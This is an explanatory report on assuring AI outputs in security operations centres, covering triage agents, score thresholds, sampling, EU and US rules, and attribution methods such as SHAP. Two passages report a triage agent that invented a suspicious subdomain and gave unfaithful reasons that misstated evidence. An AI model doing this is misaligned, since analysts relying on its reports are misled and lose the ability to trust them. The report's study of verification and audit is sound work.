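# Constraining, verifying and auditing probabilistic AI outputs in cybersecurity: what explainability requirements should mean in practice

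## AI outputs in security work and why they are probabilistic

A probabilistic output is a result that a model gives as a score or draws at random from a range of possible results, so it may be wrong. Cybersecurity teams use these outputs to judge whether an alert indicates an attack, to write reports and search queries, and in some places to disconnect a machine from the network. A system that is usually right can still be wrong in a particular case, and the text it writes reads equally well whether or not it is correct. Lawmakers, standards bodies and buyers often respond by demanding that the system be "explainable". How much this helps depends on the kind of output and the source of its errors.

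### The security operations centre

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. David S, in *To SOC or not to SOC* (2023), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists its usual members: analysts who handle alerts, engineers who look after the tools, some managers, and sometimes specialists in threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). The team is often separate from the staff who run the systems, so one group manages a service and another monitors its logs.

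Firewalls, servers, laptops and login services all write logs, each in its own format. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects these logs in one searchable store, compares them with detection rules and a baseline of ordinary activity, and raises an alert when something matches a rule or departs from the baseline. It can only analyse the logs it receives. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and logins. This leaves a blind spot over the other two, both for the SIEM and for any AI system that investigates through it.

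Triage is the first decision on an alert. A tier-1 analyst either dismisses it as harmless or escalates it to tier 2 for a full investigation. Tier 3 does forensics and looks for attackers that no alert has revealed. A needless escalation only wastes an analyst's time, but a dismissed alert may get no further review (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*), so an attack behind it can continue undetected.

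Most of the work between an alert and a decision is looking things up. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on fourteen months inside a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as tier-1 analysts. For a typical alert about an outside address, the analyst checks the address with threat-intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, looks up which device held that machine's network address at the time, and traces the device to its owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. The analyst then writes a report and attaches it to the ticket. Much of the elapsed time is spent copying values between browser tabs, and a small part is spent judging whether the intrusion is real.

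Nearly all of these investigations find no attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. When attacks are this rare, even a small error rate can produce more errors than there are attacks to find. Their rarity also explains why SOCs want to automate triage.

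### How much of this work AI does

Banstola and colleagues built an agent, a language model that works in a loop, choosing a lookup and reading the result each time, and then drafts the report. All its tools were read-only, and a person still closed each ticket. Six analysts used it on 108 real tickets between late April and the end of July 2026, and it processed 47.9% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks of the measured period.

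Surveys suggest that this arrangement is more orderly than most. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a sponsored survey of 444 practitioners by the training organisation SANS, found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (SANS Institute, 2026) summarises a separate survey of 536 practitioners, in which 27% called their deployment mature production and 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Two-thirds of practitioners in that survey had followed AI guidance in a wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% had done so more than twenty times, according to *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (Help Net Security, 2026).

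Vendors give higher figures for autonomy. Sophos told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than 50% of the cases in its managed service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by the startup Strike48. The poll found agents in 74% of SOCs, with 30% of teams allowing them high or full autonomy and 47% keeping people to execute or pre-approve actions. Both companies sell to the market they describe, and their figures measure different things from the SANS surveys. There is little independent evidence from live SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and rated only a small subset as production or field evidence.

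### Four kinds of output

A triage agent usually returns several outputs at once. In *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), the system must fill in a fixed form for each alert, with a verdict (actionable or not), a subclass for alerts that need no action, a brief rationale, and a list of the users, addresses and files involved. The form combines a judgement with several statements of fact, and each can be wrong while the others are right. It helps to sort AI outputs in security work into verdicts, factual claims, artefacts and actions.

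A verdict is a classification of the case: malicious or benign, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option.

The reports around the verdict are full of factual claims, such as that a machine contacted a certain address or that a reputation service flagged a file. Each claim should have a source that someone can look up. On one of the 108 university tickets, the agent's draft listed a specific subdomain as a suspicious indicator, but the subdomain appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup result. It had the same form as the pattern that had triggered the alert, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where the domain had come from.

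Artefacts are outputs that other people or machines use, such as detection rules, search queries, software patches and vulnerability reports. Their errors can affect later cases. A detection rule with a bad condition gives wrong results on every later event that meets that condition, while a wrong verdict affects one alert.

Actions change the state of a system. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform carries out predefined responses such as quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a user's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform may mistake regular behaviour for an incident and disrupt services by isolating its source. The university's agent could not take any of these actions, so the only harm from a failed run was a wasted investigation.

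The analysts in that study treated these outputs differently, even within a single report. They reused some or all of the draft's text on 98 of the 108 tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 72 and kept its recommended action on 74. On most of the 34 tickets where they removed the recommendation, they filed the agent's evidence and analysis almost unchanged. These figures don't measure accuracy, since the analysts chose which tickets to bring and read the draft before deciding. They do show that experienced people can accept a system's facts while rejecting its judgement, a difference that a single requirement on "the output" would not account for.

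### Rules, scores and samples

The older way to judge an event is with a written rule, such as one that raises an alert if traffic matches a certain pattern. The rule gives the same answer to the same event every time, and anyone who knows the notation can read it to see why.

A detection rule can still be wrong. At the university, one signature fired on the default domain pattern of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Attackers use tunnels, but so do students with their own devices. That signature produced 15 of the 26 alerts that the agent marked uncertain and the analysts closed as benign. Tsegai and colleagues call such an alert a "benign trigger", meaning that the rule matches exactly what its author intended but the activity is legitimate in that environment. Because a rule's mistakes are consistent, an engineer can find the condition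 that is too broad and narrow it, at the risk of letting a real attack through.

A false positive is harmless activity flagged as an attack, and a false negative is an attack treated as harmless. In the SOC, both terms apply to the detector that raises the alert and to the triage decision that follows. If the detector raises an alert on harmless activity, triage can correct that false positive by dismissing the alert. If triage dismisses an alert about a real attack, the detector was right and the false negative is a triage error. Ndichu and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of harmless alerts that a person or system judged malicious. The false negative rate is the share of attacks judged harmless.

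A classifier replaces the written condition with one learned from past examples. It takes the features of an event, x (such as the age of a domain or the hour of a login), and computes a score s(x). Separate logic then compares the score with a threshold t, which a person chooses, and flags the event if s(x) ≥ t. An event that scores 0.62 goes to an analyst if the threshold is 0.6, but nobody sees it if the threshold is 0.7. Raising t reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and no threshold eliminates both unless the scores separate attacks from harmless events perfectly.

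A classifier of this type usually returns the same score for the same input, so the uncertainty is about whether a particular event is an attack. Among many events that score 0.62, some are attacks and some are not, and the score cannot be used to tell them apart. The score is calibrated if about 62 in every 100 of these events turn out to be attacks. Many security scores are not meant to be read as probabilities. One criterion in CORTEX, for example, treats an unusual cloud login as actionable when its risk score exceeds 1,000 and there is recent activity. A score of 1,000 cannot be read as a probability until someone compares such scores with outcomes.

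Language models bring in chance a second way. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose only two words can follow "Verdict:", "benign" with probability 0.8 and "malicious" with probability 0.2. At a temperature of 1, one run in five will, on average, answer "malicious". The model then bases the rest of its output on text that includes the chosen word, so the reasons it gives will tend to support that verdict, and they will be fluent in either case.

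Lowering the temperature makes the software more likely to pick the most probable token. Halving it squares each probability before rescaling, which turns 0.8 and 0.2 into about 0.94 and 0.06. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely token, though in practice repeated runs can still differ. But the 0.8 is the probability of a word in a text, not the probability that the machine is clean. If the machine is infected, the most repeatable setting will repeat the wrong answer.

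### Explanation, verification, constraint and audit

In a routine SOC case, a workstation opens an encrypted connection to a domain that hardly any other machine in the organisation has contacted, and a signature fires. An AI system investigates, writes that the domain belongs to a software update service, and recommends closing the alert. A request for assurance about that recommendation could mean any of four things.

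An explanation is an account of why the model produced the output. For a classifier, it might be a feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs, showing for instance that the domain's rarity raised the score and its valid certificate lowered it. For a language model, it is usually a rationale, which is a set of reasons the model writes in words. In the example, the rationale would be that the domain looks like an update service. That could be wrong, and it might also have had no effect on the recommendation. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what actually determined the output. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, lists giving reasons and having those reasons correctly reflect the system's process as separate principles among its four for explainable AI.

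The university study describes a similar real case with the opposite error. A Windows machine contacted a harmless service that tells a computer its own public address. This triggered a signature because some password-stealing malware also uses such services. The alert linked to a page about one sample of that malware as documentation. The agent's draft gave wrong reasons for its verdict. It treated the sample as though it had been found on the machine, named the malware and stated that the traffic matched its behaviour.

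Verification checks whether an output is correct using evidence other than the model's own account. For the workstation, an analyst or a program would look up who registered the domain, search the SIEM for the process that opened the connection, and see what else the machine did in the same hour. This doesn't require knowing how the model works, but it can be inconclusive if the relevant logs never reached the SIEM. In Banstola and colleagues' deployment, the first version of the agent reported lookup results as text, and analysts would not accept them even when they were correct. The researchers then had the tool software attach a screenshot of each source page, which the text-only model could not have produced, and use of the agent began to rise from near zero. Other changes followed during the deployment, so the screenshots may not explain all of the increase.

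A constraint is a limit, enforced outside the model, on what it can output or do. Here it might be a policy layer, ordinary software between the model and the ticketing system, that prevents the model from closing any alert from this signature without an analyst's approval. The same layer could let the model search logs freely but block it from accessing the workstation. The constraint limits the harm a wrong recommendation can cause equally well whether the model's reasons are sound, mistaken or absent, but it gives no information about the domain. NIST's fourth principle of explainable AI is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output, which is closer to a constraint than to an explanation.

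An audit comes later. One definition in NIST's glossary describes an audit as an independent review of records and activities to assess whether controls are adequate and whether people followed policy. Suppose that six weeks later, the domain appears on a published list of attackers' servers. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision pulls the record of the alert, which shows the searches the system ran, their results, what it recommended, and who or what closed the ticket. The reviewer can then establish whether the system had permission to close the ticket, and whether closing it was a mistake given the evidence available at the time. If the SOC kept only the rationale, the reviewer has little to go on beyond the sentence about an update service.

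## What laws and standards require

Several laws can apply at once to AI in a security operations centre. A European hospital that buys an AI triage tool, for example, may come under the EU's AI Act, data protection law and cybersecurity law. Most of these laws' duties concern records, human control and reporting. Only a few concern explanations, mainly where a decision harms a particular person.

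### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its duties concern those it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a SOC tool, the provider is normally the vendor and the deployer is the organisation whose SOC runs it.

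Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor the system. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period.

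Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, a vendor could arguably comply with a log that shows when the system ran and what it returned, but not the evidence it processed. Six months of log retention is also short for security work. If an intrusion is discovered after eight months, the SOC may already have deleted the log of the alert it wrongly dismissed.

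Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. They must also describe any technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable", a qualifier that does not apply to the accuracy figures. A vendor could therefore meet much of Article 13 without a feature attribution, for instance by stating how often alerts with a given score turned out to be attacks in testing.

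Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 14 scales the oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, so these articles do not require a person to approve every output.

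Only Article 86 of the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, but need not describe how the model works internally. The right does not cover systems in the critical infrastructure category, which is the category closest to much security work.

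### When the duties start

Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. It is 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

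The postponement covers Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Someone who requests an explanation before December 2027 may therefore struggle to show that Article 86 covers the system.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Security vendors update their models often, so it is hard to predict how long the exemption will last for a given product.

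### Why much security AI falls outside

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, set out the two routes to high-risk status. A system qualifies if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires third-party assessment. It also qualifies if its use is listed in Annex III. Cybersecurity is not among the eight areas in that annex. The nearest is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

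Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components in this setting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply the same distinction, under which a system is a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of injury or damage to property. The guidelines give four examples of tools that are not safety components: a honeypot (a decoy that attracts attackers), a system that engages attackers to learn their methods, one that helps detect unauthorised access, and one that detects suspicious email addresses and stolen data.

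The guidelines also limit the category to operators that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive on the resilience of critical entities. So the same tool can be high-risk at one electricity company but not at another.

The electricity examples on the European Commission's AI Act help site show how small the difference can be between a high-risk system and one that is not. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists the first row below as high-risk and the second as not. The classifications in the other two rows come from the Commission's own wording.

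| System on an electricity grid | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in operating data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Monitors functions critical to the grid |
| Monitors grid communication networks for intrusions and malware, and alerts security staff | No | Serves only cybersecurity and runs separately from the systems that control the grid |
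| Detects anomalies in operating data for a human operator to check | No | Adds to the operator's information and has no direct safety function |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No | Is one precaution among several and cannot act by itself |

The first two systems may use similar statistical methods, and a false negative in either could precede a blackout. They differ in the data they read and the purpose their provider gives them. The first and third are much harder to separate, because both find anomalies in operating data and report them to people who make the decisions. The criterion seems to be how closely the output bears on a critical function, but the examples don't establish how close the connection must be.

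The Commission's treatment of physical security is also odd. It treats AI cameras and radar that protect the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as high-risk, but not the network monitor, which also looks for intruders. Its draft separately excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, and that description seems to cover perimeter cameras too.

Recital 55 excludes components from being safety components only if they are intended "solely" for cybersecurity. Suppose a product reads both network traffic and grid operating data, and can disconnect a controller that it classifies as compromised. Its purpose is not confined to cybersecurity, and a false positive could shut down equipment that people depend on. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a paragraph to Article 6 that makes any AI system a safety component if its failure would endanger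 health and safety. That paragraph has no exception for cybersecurity and is part of the law's operative text, while Recital 55 only aids interpretation. A vendor of such a product would be unwise to rely on the recital alone.

The guidelines may still change. They were still a draft on 3 September, when EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a paper by a network of democracy organisations, discussed them. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's article, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

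### Two exceptions: regulated products and employees

The cybersecurity exclusion covers only critical infrastructure. The European Commission says in its draft section on regulated products that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. An infusion pump with built-in AI intrusion detection is a plausible case, since a false alarm could injure a patient if it made the component stop the pump, whatever the vendor's purpose. The pump would also have to be a medical device that needs third-party assessment.

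Radio equipment, which includes most devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, once seemed the broadest route for AI cybersecurity components to count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported that a Commission document treated such components in these devices as high-risk. The July 2026 amendment narrows this route considerably, because a product no longer meets the third-party condition if it needs outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with the radio spectrum.

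The European Commission notes that manufacturers of radio equipment can already assess its basic safety themselves, without an outside body or mandatory standards. Any requirement for outside assessment will therefore usually arise from other concerns, such as spectrum use or network protection. On a plain reading, an AI intrusion detector in an ordinary home router is now not covered, though a component that affects emergency calls is a harder case.

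The amendment also moves machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For products under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, the amendment only repeats that law's existing rule that high-risk systems meeting its conditions count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. These systems still need the logs, instructions and human oversight that the AI Act requires.

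Employee monitoring probably matters to more SOCs. Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, another law firm's briefing, describes worker management as a separate high-risk category. Many security tools learn how each user normally behaves and raise an alert when that changes. Some give every employee a risk score to find people who might steal data.

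None of the examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance is a security tool, so vendors have to reason by analogy. In one example that favours them, a courier company's system tracks parcels and reports deviations to the employee in charge, and the Commission considers any monitoring of workers incidental to that purpose. A tool that compares logins with past habits to detect stolen passwords looks similar, since its purpose is to establish whether the user is really the employee.

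An insider-risk score is different because it evaluates the employee. The closest example is a background-check system that labels job applicants low, medium or high risk. The European Commission classes that system as high-risk. A provider can normally avoid high-risk status by showing that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. The Commission defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their reliability and behaviour. It contrasts profiling with a customs system that scores the risk of goods. By the same logic, a score for a laptop is less likely to be profiling than a score for its user.

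If an insider-risk tool is high-risk, the employer must tell workers and their representatives before using it. Article 86 also applies, because its exemption covers only critical infrastructure. An employee dismissed partly because of the tool's score could then demand an explanation of the score's role in the decision.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

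Most SOC decisions concern machines and are unlikely to meet this test. Blocking a suspicious address or isolating a laptop for an hour rarely has a significant effect on anyone. Automatically freezing a customer's bank account or suspending an employee might. A decision may still fall under Article 22 if a human only nominally approves it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same argument could apply to a fraud score that bank staff almost always follow.

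Where Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result.

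The Court suggested that it could be enough to show the person affected how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For a classifier that locks accounts, this means changing an input, such as the country of the login, and checking whether the score still crosses the threshold. Disclosing the algorithm or describing every step in detail would not suffice, because neither would be intelligible enough to that person. If the organisation claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

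The words "actually applied" matter for language models because a fluent rationale unrelated to the result would not describe the procedure the organisation used, even if the customer understood it. The judgment therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. Such an explanation can help the person find and contest a mistake, but the judgment does not make it a test of whether the decision was right.

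### NIS2 and DORA

No article of NIS2 or DORA requires an explanation of a model's output, despite a common claim in security marketing that both require explainable AI. NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, sets cybersecurity duties for medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services, and takes effect through each member state's national law. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied directly to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025.

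NIS2 requires organisations to manage cybersecurity risks and handle incidents. They must report a significant incident with an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must describe the incident, its severity and impact, the measures taken, and the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it. The preamble mentions AI mainly to encourage its use in detecting attacks, and says this use must comply with data protection law.

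Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets more detailed rules under NIS2 for certain digital companies, including cloud providers and managed security services. It requires them to keep and review logs and to record evidence during incident response. It also requires monitoring that minimises false positives and false negatives. For AI triage, this monitoring rule is closer to a requirement to measure errors than to explain outputs.

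DORA requires financial firms to record all ICT-related incidents and significant cyber threats, and to identify, document and address the root causes. Firms must also set alert thresholds and regularly test their detection mechanisms. Technical standards under DORA also require them to record detected anomalies, including the time and type of each. These records need not show why an AI system recommended closing an alert, so a firm could comply and still be unable to reconstruct how an alert was wrongly dismissed.

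The marketing claim that NIS2 or DORA requires an account of an AI model's reasoning may come from the phrase "root cause". The root cause of an incident might be a stolen password or an unpatched server, and investigators establish it from logs and forensic evidence. If an AI system dismissed the first alert, the investigation should cover that too, and a record of the system's searches and their results would help. An account of the model's reasoning might also be useful, but a vendor that calls it a legal requirement is overstating its case.

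### United States standards and joint guidance

The main US texts on explainability are voluntary. NIST's report IR 8312 (September 2021) sets out four principles of explainable AI, which are binding only if a contract or another rule adopts them. Under the three already described, a system should give reasons for its outputs, those reasons should be faithful, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for and with enough confidence. The fourth is that explanations should be understandable to the people who receive them.

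A buyer who asks only for "explainable AI" may get a system that gives reasons for its outputs but meets no other requirement. NIST treats the accuracy of an explanation as separate from the accuracy of a decision, so a system can describe its process accurately and still return the wrong verdict. Of NIST's principles, the one on confidence protects most against wrong answers, but only if the system can detect cases it can't judge reliably.

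The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, deals more directly with security work. NIST published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned another public draft for later that year. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of outcomes for a security programme, to securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

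The profile is organised around the framework's existing outcomes. One is that staff record the actions performed during an investigation and preserve the integrity and provenance of those records. It fits an AI investigator as well as a human one, and a team can meet it without knowing how the model works internally. US federal agencies have separate logging duties under memorandum M-26-14.

Joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies puts more weight on limiting how AI is used. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance lists poor explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose. Its mostly practical remedies include keeping people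 responsible for decisions, testing systems before relying on them, restricting their access to control networks and retaining a safe way to operate when the AI fails. It also advises against using language models to make safety decisions in these environments.

Joint guidance on AI agents, published in 2026, takes a similar approach. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks, giving each agent only the access it needs, and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. The university agent would fit this advice fairly well, since its tools were read-only and a person had to review its drafts before closing a ticket.

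### What each text requires

| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | **Record:** automatic logs, kept for at least six months. Article 26 also requires competent human oversight. |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | **Information for deployers:** accuracy, limits and how to interpret outputs. **Explanation:** a description of any such capability, where applicable. |
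| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, with deployers assigning the staff | **Check and limit:** people able to question, override and stop the system. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure | **Explanation:** the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects a person. |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22, with C-203/22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people solely by automated means | **Explanation:** the procedure and principles actually applied. **Limit:** such decisions only under listed exceptions. **Check:** human intervention on request, where the basis is contract or consent. |
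| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors, through national law | **Record:** incident reports with the probable cause. Detailed rules for some digital companies add logs and the reduction of detection errors. |
| DORA | Financial firms | **Record:** incidents, significant threats and root causes. **Check:** regular tests of detection mechanisms. |
| NIST IR 8312 | Nobody (voluntary) | **Explanation:** reasons that are understandable and faithful. **Limit:** operation only within design conditions and with sufficient confidence. |
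| NIST IR 8596, preliminary draft | Nobody (voluntary) | **Record:** investigation records with their integrity preserved, through the Cybersecurity Framework. |
| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | Nobody (advisory) | **Limit:** restricted access, safe fallback and no safety decisions by language models. **Check:** testing and human oversight. |
| Joint guidance on AI agents | Nobody (advisory) | **Limit:** minimal access and low-risk tasks first. **Check:** human approval for consequential actions. |

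## What an explanation shows about a model's output

The laws and standards that call for an explanation mostly don't specify a technique, and vendors supply very different kinds. A SOC may receive a chart of the features behind a score, a small decision tree that imitates a larger model, a paragraph from a language model, or an analysis of the numbers inside the model. A faithful explanation of any of these kinds describes how the system arrived at an output, but the output may still be wrong.

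A local explanation covers one output, such as the verdict on a single alert, while a global explanation covers a model's behaviour across many cases. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) also sorts explanations by form. Some divide a score among the input features, some state a rule the case satisfied, and some give a counterfactual, the most similar case that would have received the opposite verdict.

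### Dividing a score among the features

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, comes from game theory. When several players win a prize together, the Shapley value is a way to divide it fairly. SHAP treats the features as players and the model's score as the prize. The share of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The result is the average rise in the score when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

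Suppose a classifier uses two features. Feature A is that a machine contacted a rare domain, and feature B is that the program that made the connection had no valid signature from its publisher. The score is 0.05 with neither feature, 0.35 with A alone, 0.15 with B alone and 0.95 with both.

| Order | Rise when A joins | Rise when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 |
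| B, then A | 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 |

A receives 0.55 and B receives 0.35. The shares add up to 0.90, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

The formula does not include whether the alert was an attack. Two workstations could have both features, one because it is running malware and the other because it is running an unsigned in-house tool that contacts a new company server. Both would score 0.95 and get the same, arithmetically exact attribution, even though the second alert is a false positive.

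The shares also don't show how the features combine. On their own, A adds 0.30 and B adds 0.10. The remaining 0.50 appears only when they occur together, and the Shapley value splits it equally. A different model that scored 0.05 with neither feature, 0.60 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.95 with both would have the same attribution for this alert. But with a threshold of 0.5, it would flag every machine that contacted a rare domain, while the original model would flag those machines only if B was also present.

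An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of features: 4 scores for two features, but more than 10^40 for a detector with 135. SHAP tools therefore often estimate the shares from a random sample of combinations, which brings chance into the explanation as well as the output. The software must also decide what "absent" means, because a real record has a value in every field. It might insert a zero, an average or a value from another record, and the attribution depends on that choice.

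LIME, another common method, also works by sampling. It creates random variants of the case, obtains the model's score for each, and fits a linear formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. Such methods need only the model's outputs, so an outsider can apply them to a vendor's product.

Integrated Gradients needs access to the inside of the model. It starts from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the slope of the score f along the way:

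r(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

It involves no random sampling, so it gives the same answer on every run. A different baseline can still give a different answer.

### Tests on security models

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) was the first broad comparison of these methods in security. It applied six attribution methods to four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that finds vulnerabilities in source code. It compared the methods on accuracy, sparsity (whether an explanation singles out few enough features for a person to examine), completeness (whether a method gives a usable answer for every input), stability between runs, speed and robustness to attack.

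To measure accuracy, they removed the features that a method ranked highest and recorded how quickly the model's score fell. A quick fall meant the method had found features that mattered to the model. This tests faithfulness to the model, so a method can pass even when the model's verdict is wrong. The table gives averages over the four networks. Overlap is the share of top-ranked features that stayed the same between runs on the same input.

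| Method | Score left as top features go (lower is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

The three methods that sample at random (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a variant designed for security) had an overlap of at most 0.5 on every network. An analyst who ran the same explanation twice would on average have seen at least half of the top features change. The other three methods compute their explanations directly from the network. LRP, for instance, passes the score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant.

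The methods also contradicted one another. In one code snippet with a buffer overflow (a write past the end of allotted memory), Integrated Gradients marked a function call as important to the detection, while LIME marked the same call as evidence against it.

The completeness results matter most for triage. Sampling methods change a file's features until some variants get the opposite verdict. Removing a few malicious features makes malware look harmless, but removing features from a harmless file rarely makes it look malicious. In one of the Android datasets, only 31% of harmless apps produced enough variants with the opposite verdict for a meaningful explanation, and for many of the rest an analyst would get an empty one. These methods are therefore least dependable when an alert is dismissed as harmless, which is the decision a SOC is least likely to revisit.

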